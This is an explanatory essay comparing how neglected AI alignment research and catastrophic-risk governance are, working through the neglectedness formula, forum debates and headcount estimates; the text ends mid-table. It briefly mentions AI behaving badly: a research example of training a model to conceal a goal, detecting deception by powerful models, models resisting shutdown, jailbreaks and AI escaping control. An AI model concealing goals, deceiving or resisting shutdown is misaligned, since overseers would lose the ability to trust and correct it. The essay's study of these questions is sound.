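# Which is more neglected: AI alignment research or governance of catastrophic AI risk?

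## What does it mean to call a field neglected?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by escaping human control or helping a small group build a biological weapon. Most people who work to reduce this risk either do scientific and engineering work on the AI systems or work on the laws, institutions and agreements that bind the companies and states building them. Both groups are small compared with the industry they hope to influence, and people choosing a career or a place to donate often ask which is more neglected. The word has a fairly exact meaning in the literature on choosing between causes, but people use it in several senses in conversation, which probably explains some of the disagreement about alignment and governance.

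### The fields

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. For example, an alignment researcher might train a small language model to conceal a goal, then test whether a classifier that uses the model's internal activity can identify the conversations in which it does so. Most headcounts use a wider category, technical safety research, which also includes safeguards against misuse, evaluations of what models can do, and work on robustness (reliable behaviour on strange or hostile inputs).

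Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. A capabilities researcher, perhaps at the same company as alignment researchers, might spend the day comparing two training runs to see which mix of practice problems makes the model better at writing software. This definition relies on the main aim because the two fields overlap, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product.

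Catastrophic-risk governance is research, advocacy and government work on laws, institutions and agreements meant to prevent very large-scale harm from AI. Someone in the field might spend a day drafting a clause that requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a regulator, then calling a legislator's aide to argue about who would enforce it. Many people do other AI policy work, which has a different main aim, such as fairness in hiring software, a firm's commercial interests or military advantage.

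### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Someone deciding where to help wants to know the marginal value of each option, which is the good that one more person or dollar would do, given what others already spend. The usual tool for estimating it came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the tool in quantitative form.

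The derivation is short. Let R be the resources a problem receives, counted in people. Let p(R) be the share of the problem that those resources solve, between 0 and 1. (For a problem that people either solve or fail to solve, read p as the probability of success.) Let I be the value of solving the whole problem. The good done is then I × p(R), and the marginal value is its slope:

marginal value = I × dp/dR

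Nobody can look up dp/dR for a field like AI governance. But multiplying and dividing by R splits it into pieces that are easier to think about:

I × dp/dR = I × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

I is the importance of the problem, or its scale: how much better the world would be with the problem solved.

The middle term, R × dp/dR, is tractability. It measures how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve, so increasing resources by 1 per cent solves a share of the problem equal to about a hundredth of R × dp/dR. 80,000 Hours, which calls this factor solvability, used to score it qualitatively but now asks what share of the problem doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10 per cent or more where progress is easy, and 1 per cent where it is slow.

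The remaining term, 1/R, is the proportional increase in the field when one person joins. One more person enlarges a field of ten by 10%, but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%. The term is called neglectedness because it depends only on how many people already work in the field and is larger when there are fewer of them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reached nearly the same product another way, by comparing spending a dollar on research today with holding it for a year. The value of spending now is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the answer a year sooner, k is a constant and z is the total spent on the problem so far. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors and took the match as some evidence that they are robust.

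The factorisation holds for any shape of p, so it does not by itself favour small fields. R also appears in the tractability term. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a backyard. Doubling the money removes twice as much rubbish, until none remains. Here p is proportional to R, so tractability rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls. The two cancel, and one more person hauling rubbish achieves the same amount however many are already doing it. Neglectedness is informative about marginal value only if returns diminish.

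### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that they diminish logarithmically. Suppose that over some range p(R) = a + k ln R, where a and k are constants. Then dp/dR = k/R, tractability is just k, and

marginal value = I × k/R

With I and k fixed, marginal value is proportional to 1/R. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the corresponding rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

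Part of the case for using a logarithm is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa during the 2000s would have saved a child's life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. This supports diminishing returns, but not any particular curve.

Cotton-Barratt gives two arguments for this curve, the first of which concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty. Someone who can't tell whether a problem needs ten person-years of work or ten thousand has little reason to expect the solution in one doubling of effort rather than the next, so each doubling gets about the same chance of success. A thousandfold increase in effort is about ten doublings. If the chance of success over that range is 50%, each doubling adds about 5 percentage points, and k is about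 0.07. Cotton-Barratt includes political lobbying as well as research among problems of this type, which is relevant to comparing alignment research with governance.

When a problem's difficulty could fall anywhere in a wide range, any one person's effort is also less likely to be decisive. Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that treating the difficulty as known would greatly overstate the value of extra work. It suggests this may apply both to open questions in alignment and to getting certain policies enacted.

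The other argument concerns a field made up of many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single breakthrough is worth far more than the rest. Then about as many problems take between 100 and 200 units of work as take between 200 and 400. Solving the harder group takes twice as much work and yields the same benefit, so each doubling of total effort again produces about the same progress.

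The logarithmic approximation is less accurate at the extremes. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, a field has 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them in parallel. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value would halve as total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but in the model it falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, close to the predicted 2. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the gap comes from the model's fixed list of problems, because real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

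Very young fields may be a more serious exception. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful proxy for progress, as Cotton-Barratt says. Still, alignment and catastrophic-risk governance are both young, and a square root flattens more slowly than a logarithm.

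### Five hundred people and six hundred

Suppose two fields work on equally important problems, each worth a million units of good if solved, and doubling the number of people in either field would solve 5 per cent of its problem. If one field has 500 people and the other has 600, an extra person is worth about 144 units in the smaller field and 120 in the larger, a ratio of 600/500, or 1.2.

A small change in one estimate would erase that lead. If doubling the larger field would solve 6 per cent of its problem instead of 5, the two fields would tie. At 7 per cent, an extra person would do more good in the larger field, 168 units against 144. Probably no one can estimate the effect of doubling alignment research or governance work to within one or two percentage points.

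The value of an extra person also depends on how a field's returns change as it grows. If both fields follow the same curve, an extra person in the smaller field has the following value relative to one in the larger field.

| How progress grows with people | Marginal value varies with | Extra person in the field of 500, relative to the field of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of R | 1/R | 1.20 |
| Square root of R | 1/√R | 1.10 |
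| In proportion to R | nothing (constant) | 1.00 |
| Square of R | R | 0.83 |

The bottom row describes increasing returns, where each new person makes the others more productive. 80,000 Hours thinks this can happen when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but expects diminishing returns in broad areas.

Some writers argue that tractability deserves less attention than the other two factors because it varies less. Kwa supposes that one doubling of resources has a 10 per cent chance of solving a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to reach the same chance, and most solvable problems look easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, but such problems are rare. Kwa concludes that most problems are within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar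 view for problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy.

Some differences in resources are much larger than a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year for global health with under $100 million for the effort to tackle factory farming, and a donor can learn a great deal from a gap of more than a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a tenfold difference, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. Fields of 500 and 600 people differ by a factor of only 1.2, or 0.16 of a point.

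R can also be measured in more than one way. For a problem that needs one lasting solution, such as a malaria vaccine, R should count all the work ever done. For one that needs constant upkeep, such as supplying bed nets that wear out in two years, current spending is the better measure. Alignment research looks more like the vaccine. Governance is perhaps a mixture, since a statute can last for decades but somebody has to defend and enforce it. The choice of measure can matter more than the difference between 500 and 600. Cotton-Barratt's formula for steady growth gives a total of about 2,500 person-years for a field of 500 people that has grown by 25 per cent a year, and about 5,500 for one that has grown by 10 per cent a year.

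R has to cover the same problem as I. If that problem is "catastrophe from AI", then alignment researchers and governance specialists share a single R, and neither group can be more neglected than the other. The comparison makes sense only if each field has its own part of the problem and I is the value of solving that part. An analyst who credits governance with averting every kind of AI catastrophe, but counts only the few people drafting treaties, will make the field look more promising than it is. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem. Work by people with other motives then lowers the estimate of solvability, because they will already have tried some of the promising approaches.

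### The Founders Pledge version

Researchers at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, objected to splitting marginal value into three factors. The factors are supposed to help when marginal value is hard to estimate. But anyone who can put numbers on all three, as 80,000 Hours defines them, has already estimated marginal value, so measuring neglectedness separately seems unnecessary. Defenders of multiplying the factors reply that it is easier to guess how much doubling the resources would achieve, and separately count the people already working on the problem, than to guess the effect of the next $1,000 directly.

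The Founders Pledge researchers define tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra unit of resources, or dp/dR with no R in front. Marginal value is then importance times tractability, and neglectedness is one of several things that determine tractability instead of a separate factor. On a graph of good done against resources, importance sets the height that the curve can reach, and neglectedness reflects how far along it the field has come. The steepness depends on how strong the opposition is, whether anyone has a political or economic incentive to solve the problem, and how much coordination a solution needs.

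In practice, an analyst first ranks problems by their importance relative to the resources they receive. The analyst then judges how other factors affect tractability, as if the problems were equally neglected, and decides without calculating a total score whether the differences are big enough to overturn the first ranking. For the fields of 500 and 600 people, the smaller one starts slightly ahead, and almost any firm view about political opposition or the state of the science would determine the final ranking.

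Both definitions give the same marginal value, but the revised Founders Pledge definition makes it harder to count one fact twice. Someone might call alignment tractable because so much easy work remains undone, then add a bonus because so few people work on it. Under the product definition, they should have judged tractability by the effect of a proportional increase in resources. Under the revised definition, there is no bonus to add, though the answer is less definite. The starting rank also still assumes diminishing returns, so the revision does not make a headcount a reliable guide in a field where returns behave differently.

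### Few, too few, and worth joining

When people call a field neglected without using a formula, they may mean that it has few resources (1/R in the formulas). This is the only sense in which counting can show whether a field is neglected, and people must first agree whom to count.

They may mean instead that the field has fewer resources than its problem deserves. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* leans toward this meaning when it asks whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources". Its example is medical research, where cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times the annual funding. Tuberculosis research therefore gets about a twelfth as much money per death, although its $800 million a year is not small in absolute terms.

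Under logarithmic returns, the best way to divide a fixed workforce is in proportion to each field's importance times its tractability (I × k), because an additional person then adds the same value in every field. The 1,100 people in the example should split evenly, so the field of 500 is 50 short. If nobody moves between the fields, new recruits add more value in the smaller field until 100 have joined it. Saying that a field has too few people therefore implies a claim about its importance and tractability as well as its numbers.

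Lastly, people may mean that one more person would do a lot of good in the field. That is marginal value, which the comparison is trying to estimate, so "neglected" in this sense cannot be evidence for it. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the related point that the three factors can be formally defined so that they multiply exactly to expected value, but then they stop being heuristics, and people probably do not apply them that way.

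The word "neglected" is most useful when it describes how little effort a problem currently receives. This can help estimate the value of additional work, but the estimate can be wrong. A field of thirty people may be small because nobody has found a workable approach, in which case one more person will achieve little. Coefficient Giving says that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it also funds work in crowded fields when the problem is important enough.

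## Who says alignment is more neglected, and who says governance is?

Writers who say governance is more neglected usually compare it with technical research. Those who emphasize that alignment is neglected tend to compare it with capabilities research, or with the difficulty of the problem, and often leave governance out. The two groups can therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about where to work.

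Writers in this debate repeatedly use five measures of neglect: the effort a field receives now, that effort relative to the opposition the field faces, that effort relative to what the problem needs, the attention the field gets within one community, and the effort they expect it to receive in future. The table applies all five to two fields, using invented figures.

| Comparison | Alignment | Governance | More neglected |
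|---|---|---|---|
| People working on it now | 400 | 200 | Governance |
| Opponents per worker | 50 (20,000 in all) | 10 (2,000 in all) | Alignment |
| Share of the necessary workforce in place | 5% of 8,000 | 20% of 1,000 | Alignment |
| Share of posts on one forum | 45% | 15% | Governance |
| People expected in five years | 1,200 | 3,000 | Alignment |

The choice of row can reverse the advice to a newcomer. Suppose the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, and returns are logarithmic. Going by current headcount, an extra person is worth twice as much in governance. But if each problem needs one solution by the end of the five years, and early work counts as much as late work, then total person-years matter instead. If both fields grow in a straight line, alignment will accumulate 4,000 person-years and governance 8,000, so an extra person-year is worth twice as much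 in alignment.

### Effort now

*The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* (2022) was an early call for funders to set money aside for law, policy and social science, because talent and funding went overwhelmingly to technical projects. Its author, a doctoral researcher in law with an earlier degree in AI, posted it on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money). The author had studied AI-generated evidence in criminal cases and found that developers of flawed systems often knew how to fix them but didn't, because unsafe systems were quicker and cheaper to build. Companies might likewise fail to use a technical solution to alignment unless the law required it, the author argued, and law develops slowly.

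When a reader asked how many people worked in each field, the author had no figures, only impressions from conferences and lists of resources. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already made over $80 million in AI governance grants, and doubted that the field lacked interest from funders. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written by a grantmaker in the field, supports that doubt, reporting that the grantmaker's team had struggled since about 2015 to find governance grants with a high return. If good projects are scarce, low spending is weak evidence that another dollar would achieve much, though a person able to start a good project might achieve a great deal.

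Michael Dickens (2025), in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, makes the most direct claim that policy is more neglected. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned the work to find overlooked projects. Dickens reasons that AI companies and philanthropists both spend heavily on technical safety research, while philanthropists spend less on policy and companies' policy spending mostly opposes safety regulation. Many grantmakers are also looking for overlooked technical ideas. Dickens chose to examine policy advocacy "primarily because it's much more neglected", but had not seriously tried to estimate total spending.

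The claim depends on whether corporate policy spending counts as governance. Dickens excludes most of it because it works against the goal of governance. Someone who counted all AI policy spending, whatever its purpose, might well rank the fields the other way.

It also applies more strongly to advocacy than to governance as a whole. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate that there are three governance researchers for every advocate, and thinks policy research now has diminishing returns. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for all research, technical and policy combined. That comparison counts a think-tank analyst's papers about AI treaties as research, the better-funded category.

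Neglectedness was less prominent in Dickens's earlier reasoning. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* based its case for policy mainly on doubt that researchers would solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrived. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* listed the greater neglect of policy and advocacy among its three main premises. Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, despite expecting the campaign to fail. The 2025 piece presents a global ban as only the least bad plan available, so the donation reflects a low opinion of the alternatives as well as a belief that policy and advocacy are underfunded.

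### Attention within one community

Some arguments for governance concern the priorities of a few thousand people who read the same forums. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024), a forum user called sammyboiz argues that effective altruists give alignment too much priority and advocacy too little. The argument has three premises:

- Much alignment research also advances capabilities, and so brings dangerous systems closer.
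- The most advanced models are inside a few companies, where outside researchers can do less with them.
- A company in a race may ignore a safeguard that costs time and money, even if an outsider discovers it.

From these three premises, sammyboiz concludes that effective altruists should campaign for a pause, a slowdown or an international treaty. Each premise is a reason to expect alignment research to do less good, however many people work on it. The post asserts that governance gets too little attention, but its premises would support moving people into governance even if the two fields were the same size.

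The replies show that the conclusion depends little on whether alignment is hard. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, agreed with the post, partly because alignment had proved harder than people expected. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, replied that alignment looked much easier than people had thought in 2015, since language models at the time of his reply generally followed their users' intentions and did not resist being shut down. Another reader observed that both views were reasons to favour governance. Barnett agreed but said they were reasons for different kinds of governance. Governments most need ways to delay AI systems that nobody can trust if alignment is hard, whereas preventing misuse and war matters more if it is easy.

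In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Seehrich and Schmidt (2025) asked a similar question about LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, and concluded that much more effort should go to governance and outreach. They noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, had turned to informing policymakers and the public. They argued that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state even if every AI system did as its owner wished. They also cited the campaign group ControlAI, which emailed British parliamentarians without any prior contacts, got 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of those it met to sign a statement on extinction risk.

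ControlAI's result is evidence that an untried approach can work, which is relevant to tractability. The result surprised the people in AI safety who heard about it, which may suggest that few had tried the approach. A third of the people who met with ControlAI signed, but the share must be lower among everyone it emailed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the premise. He classified a sample of posts tagged as being about AI and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% possibly so. One of the authors judged the same posts by their titles and got 12 to 15%. The estimates differed because Habryka counted anything with a bearing on policy, while the author counted only posts about policy.

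Even if people agreed on the percentage, it would be a poor guide to effort. Seehrich and Schmidt wondered whether governance people were talking elsewhere. Commenters suggested that many policy writers publish in their own newsletters, and that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance or outreach and had little reason to signal to other forum users. A community can also discuss a subject constantly while few of its members work on it.

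### Effort against opponents

The 2026 forum post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* compares the $310,000 that the largest safety advocacy group spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from AI companies lobbying against safety advocates, over 300 times as much. Research groups, meanwhile, were receiving grants of tens of millions of dollars each. The post argues that companies can ignore safety research until legislation makes them use it, so individual donors should fund groups that can lobby without limit, which many large foundations avoid funding.

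The post also reports that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving made for AI in 2025 were for policy work. A reader listed five more worth over $1 million each, and the author conceded that searching the database for the word "policy" had been a weak method. The lobbying comparison doesn't depend on that count. But Dickens objected in the comments that the division between research and advocacy mattered more than a charity's legal form, and the author agreed.

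For alignment, the corresponding comparison is with capabilities research. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. Dickens can call alignment starved of resources and still call governance more neglected, because the first claim compares alignment with capabilities research and the second compares it with governance.

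Philip Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues for alignment by comparing spending on it with investment in AI. Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argues that safety laws are hard to pass while public attention is low and governments fear losing a technological race. Alignment research is easier for politicians to support, Fox says, because every party wants protection against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. To show that the field is also small, Fox adds an estimate of at most $176 million a year from companies, universities and philanthropists to $100 million for government safety institutes. Allowing a generous margin, Fox sets a ceiling of $400 million, about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024.

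Fox expects plenty of easy progress at that level of spending and proposes a Global Alignment Fund. Fox estimates that world spending would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries with existing or planned safety institutes each contributed 1% of their government research budgets. Fox's "alignment" includes safeguards against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), so the figure covers most of technical safety research. Persuading 11 governments to contribute is governance work, so a donor convinced by Fox might fund lobbying before research.

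Being heavily outnumbered by opponents does not by itself make another person more valuable to a field. Suppose each side's chance of prevailing equals its share of the total effort. With the invented figures above, one more person raises the chance of success by about 0.04 percentage points in governance and 0.005 in alignment, even though alignment is more heavily outnumbered. When opponents vastly outnumber a field, the gain from one recruit is roughly one divided by the number of opponents, and the field's own size hardly matters. This model fits a vote in a legislature better than alignment, because capabilities researchers are not trying to make alignment fail.

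### Effort against need

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cites the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers, but also considers what the alignment researchers work on. Current alignment techniques rely on people to judge a model's output. Aschenbrenner argued that these techniques will fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, once it does things that people can't reliably judge. He wrote that "barely anyone" was attacking this central difficulty, and that most alignment researchers were working on abstract theory or on techniques that would also fail at that point. On this view, the relevant field is much smaller than a headcount suggests. Critics of governance research could make a similar argument by excluding every policy paper that no legislator would use.

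Dickens argued against funding alignment because expected spending was far below what a solution would probably cost. The model in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* treats a donation like a vote, which changes the result only if it breaks a tie, so a gift to alignment research makes the difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of the cost of a solution. Dickens's median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion.

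Dickens gave both guesses very wide margins of error, so the ranges for likely cost and likely spending overlap, and a donation has some chance of changing the outcome. With narrow margins, it would have practically none. Using inputs that Dickens calls made up, the model found policy about three times as cost-effective as technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised that advantage to more than 1,000 times, and it disappeared if researchers had nearly an even chance of solving alignment without government help. Dickens decided to support policy before building the model.

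How far a shortfall lowers the value of a donation depends on how uncertain the cost of solving the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a solution is about as likely to come in the next doubling of effort as in any later one. On that assumption, a field with 1% of its median requirement is still worth joining. Dickens thinks the median estimate is more informative than this assumption implies. So anyone who says that alignment has a hundredth of what it needs should also say how sure they are of the amount needed.

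### Expected future effort

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) made the clearest case for considering how much attention AI risk will get in the future. It appeared in November 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Barnett argued that many stories about AI catastrophe assumed society would ignore the danger until it was too late. But the executive order, a British summit, congressional hearings and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists had all come while AI was doing little harm. Barnett also expected AI to improve visibly over years, giving governments time to see the dangers. Barnett therefore expected substantial regulation without any special push, and estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by powerful models.

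Barnett concluded that people worried about AI risk should ask which problems would still be neglected after society responded. In policy, that meant working to make sure the rules were well designed instead of campaigning for rules of any kind. Barnett did not conclude that alignment as a whole would stay neglected, because public concern might also lead others to solve some alignment problems, perhaps including deception. One problem that might stay neglected was the slow drift of future AI systems' values away from human values. Barnett's argument therefore distinguishes between problems within each field but does not rank one field as more neglected than the other.

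Much depends on whether the attention of 2023 would have come without campaigning. Barnett thought its timing suggested that impressive new language models caused it, more than any campaign by effective altruists. But if campaigners were responsible for a good part of it, they can't leave and expect the effort to continue. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how American federal policy removed barriers for industry, an AI bill stalled in Britain, and the European Union delayed and trimmed its AI Act. Those retreats are some evidence against Barnett's forecast, though the period it covers has years left.

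Fox's argument depends on timing too. In March 2025, Fox thought a "wake-up moment", such as a serious accident or sudden job losses, was likely within one to three years and would bring calls for stronger safeguards. Until then, Fox thought, it would be easier to ask for alignment funding. An advocate of governance could accept all of this and still argue that somebody must draft the laws beforehand.

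### Too few people in both

Richard Ngo, who has worked on both alignment and governance, gives advice that makes the question of which is more neglected almost irrelevant for an individual. *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) argues that the whole area is young and small, and that useful things often remain undone simply because nobody has got round to them. Ngo thinks a great fit between person and job matters more than most differences between jobs, so people should choose mainly by what they do well and enjoy.

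Alignment lacked mentors, so a beginner's priority was to find a good supervisor, possibly outside the field. In governance, Ngo listed about two dozen topics that no expert in the world was applying to AGI. They included detecting data centres, keeping logs on AI chips that would reveal any tampering, and working out how the US government could audit technology companies. Ngo thought someone with no background might advance knowledge of one such topic within six months. Many of these topics need an engineer, so when someone takes one up, it is harder to say whether alignment or governance has gained a person.

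Ngo's remark about mentors and Barnett's forecast together give perhaps the best argument that alignment will be the more neglected field. As AI becomes more visible, governments, lawyers and journalists can move into policy quickly, while the alignment field can grow only as fast as its few experienced researchers can supervise new ones. Neither Ngo nor Barnett draws this conclusion. The argument assumes that the newcomers to policy will care about catastrophe, and that the alignment field can't recruit supervisors from the rest of machine learning.

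### Facts and comparisons

A careful count of people and money could settle part of the disagreement by showing that Dickens's claim about totals, or the one in the 2022 post, is wrong. Neither claim rests on such a count. Barnett's forecast can be checked as time passes. Whether alignment research speeds up capabilities, as sammyboiz holds, is also a question of fact, but the answer would affect how valuable the research is, not how neglected it is.

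The field has very little money for its task by either Fox's ceiling of $400 million a year or Dickens's guess of $1 billion in total. Fox infers that additional money will bring easy progress, while Dickens infers that it will probably fall far short of a solution. They disagree about how returns change as funding grows, which a headcount would not resolve.

Other disputes arise because people compare the fields in different ways, so they may disagree about which is neglected even if they all have their facts right. A foundation that can move money between the fields needs to know what each receives now and will receive later. A campaigner facing a vote needs to know how strong the other side is, and a forum moderator may care only about the balance of posts.

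## How many people work on alignment and on catastrophic-risk governance?

The most complete public count, from September 2025, is about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. On those figures, governance is about a sixth smaller, but the errors in the count are probably considerably larger than that difference.

Stephen McAleese compiled the count and had made a similar one in 2022. Both use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

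### The 2022 count

McAleese's first post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which mostly excluded work on self-driving cars or biased software. McAleese listed every organisation that seemed to qualify and estimated how many people at each worked on safety full time. The most reliable source was a web page naming an organisation's researchers. If there wasn't one, McAleese asked someone who worked there, counted the people who had written its safety papers, or used staff figures from LinkedIn.

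The technical table came to 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558, and the non-technical table to 86, with a range of 41 to 203. McAleese rounded the totals to 300 and 100. The ends of each range are the sums of the organisations' lower and upper bounds, so reaching either end would require all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction. The true uncertainty about the people on the list was probably smaller. The ranges are of little use for estimating how many people the list missed.

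The largest technical entry was 80 "other" researchers, mostly independents, students and people on training programmes. McAleese first based this number on the people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. After a reader pointed out that several of the site's most prominent authors were already listed under their employers, McAleese looked up each recent author.

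Readers also disputed the non-technical figure, which was 93 in the first version. One thought 55 was more accurate because many of the organisations listed, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, had few or no researchers focused on safety. The reader had heard that well under 10 people at CSET worked on safety. McAleese dropped two organisations that had no full-time researchers and lowered the counts for several others, but left CSET at 10 because it had published over 20 papers that year, about half of them on AI governance. McAleese considered the technical estimate more accurate, having spent more time on it and found technical research easier to define.

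A few months later, Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) gave three estimates for 80,000 Hours. The estimates exclude people still in training and work that reduces existential risk only indirectly. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The second adapted a calculation by Gavin Leech that included academics, and the third re-sorted McAleese's list.

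| Hilton's starting point | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Technical per governance FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 1.3 |
| Leech's calculation | 580 | 100 | 5.8 |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 | 81 | 3.3 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates for each field, which gave about 312 people in technical work and 107 in governance. Hilton reported a total of roughly 400, with three quarters in technical research and a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. All three estimates cover the same fields, under the same rules, at about the same date. Governance is smaller than technical research in all of them, but in one it is nearly as large and in another it is less than a fifth of the size.

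### The 2025 count

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) again listed organisations and estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. McAleese called each final figure an intuitive guess. The 2025 tables have no ranges and no row for independent researchers, though a few individuals have their own rows.

The totals in the post don't quite match its tables. The technical table originally listed Apart Research twice. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the rows now add up to 629, but the table still shows the old total of 645. Three of the groups, with 25 people between them, closed in 2024, which leaves 604. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 people, while the table has 45 rows that add up to 489. These discrepancies are too small to affect the ranking.

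The scope of the count matters more, because the 2025 post does not repeat the 2022 definition and its non-technical table includes organisations that the old definition would have excluded.

### Who is in the tables

The technical table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Several readers thought these numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), based on each company's research agenda and publications. McAleese accepted that the companies might have grown past these figures and that many other employees might do some safety work. Ten engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety would add the equivalent of two full-time staff, but an outsider couldn't identify them from a team page.

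The table also undercounts university research. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The researcher also objected that the post counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do safety research in ordinary departments without using the label.

The main problem with the non-technical table is that it includes people who work on something else. The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, accounts for 50 of the 489. Some of its staff deal with systemic risks from the most advanced models, but others handle copyright, transparency or the promotion of European AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York account for 15 each. Both mainly study how AI affects people now, through surveillance,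 public services, work and the power of large companies. CSET accounts for 20, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge for 25. A Leverhulme researcher told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

McAleese replied that the staff figures for such organisations were already meant to cover only people working on safety, but might be too high. The table therefore mixes organisations where McAleese counted only some of the staff with ones where all staff count, and does not show which are which.

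### Counts from 2026

In the spring of 2026, MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, paid for a survey of the whole field's headcount and spending. The contractor who gathered the data left the totals for MATS to publish, but described some of the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). One person held senior positions at four organisations, because people who fund new groups often become their advisers or directors. A fellowship for young researchers devoted between 10 and 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as biosecurity and climate. Safe Superintelligence, a company with about 50 employees and $3 billion in funding, had published almost nothing about what its staff do.

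The notes also show errors in McAleese's non-technical table. It lists the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10 FTEs, but the contractor found that the association is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own. The table also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has nine.

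Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gives a rougher figure for the companies, suggesting that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such flights carry between 150 and 400 passengers. McAleese's technical table lists 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, so Olson's comparison also suggests that the table undercounts, although the column may count as safety staff some people McAleese would leave out.

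### A narrow and a broad recount

Comparing alignment with catastrophic-risk governance requires a narrower count than McAleese's. On the technical side, it should leave out the organisations that McAleese lists under evaluations, security and forecasting, and those that mainly train or house other researchers. On the governance side, it should leave out organisations with a different main aim, as well as forecasters and grantmakers, who serve both fields. Only some of the work at three of the remaining large institutions is relevant. The recount below applies the Leverhulme researcher's estimate of a quarter to all three, which is a guess for CSET and the European AI Office.

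| | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Active people in the 2025 tables | 604 | 489 |
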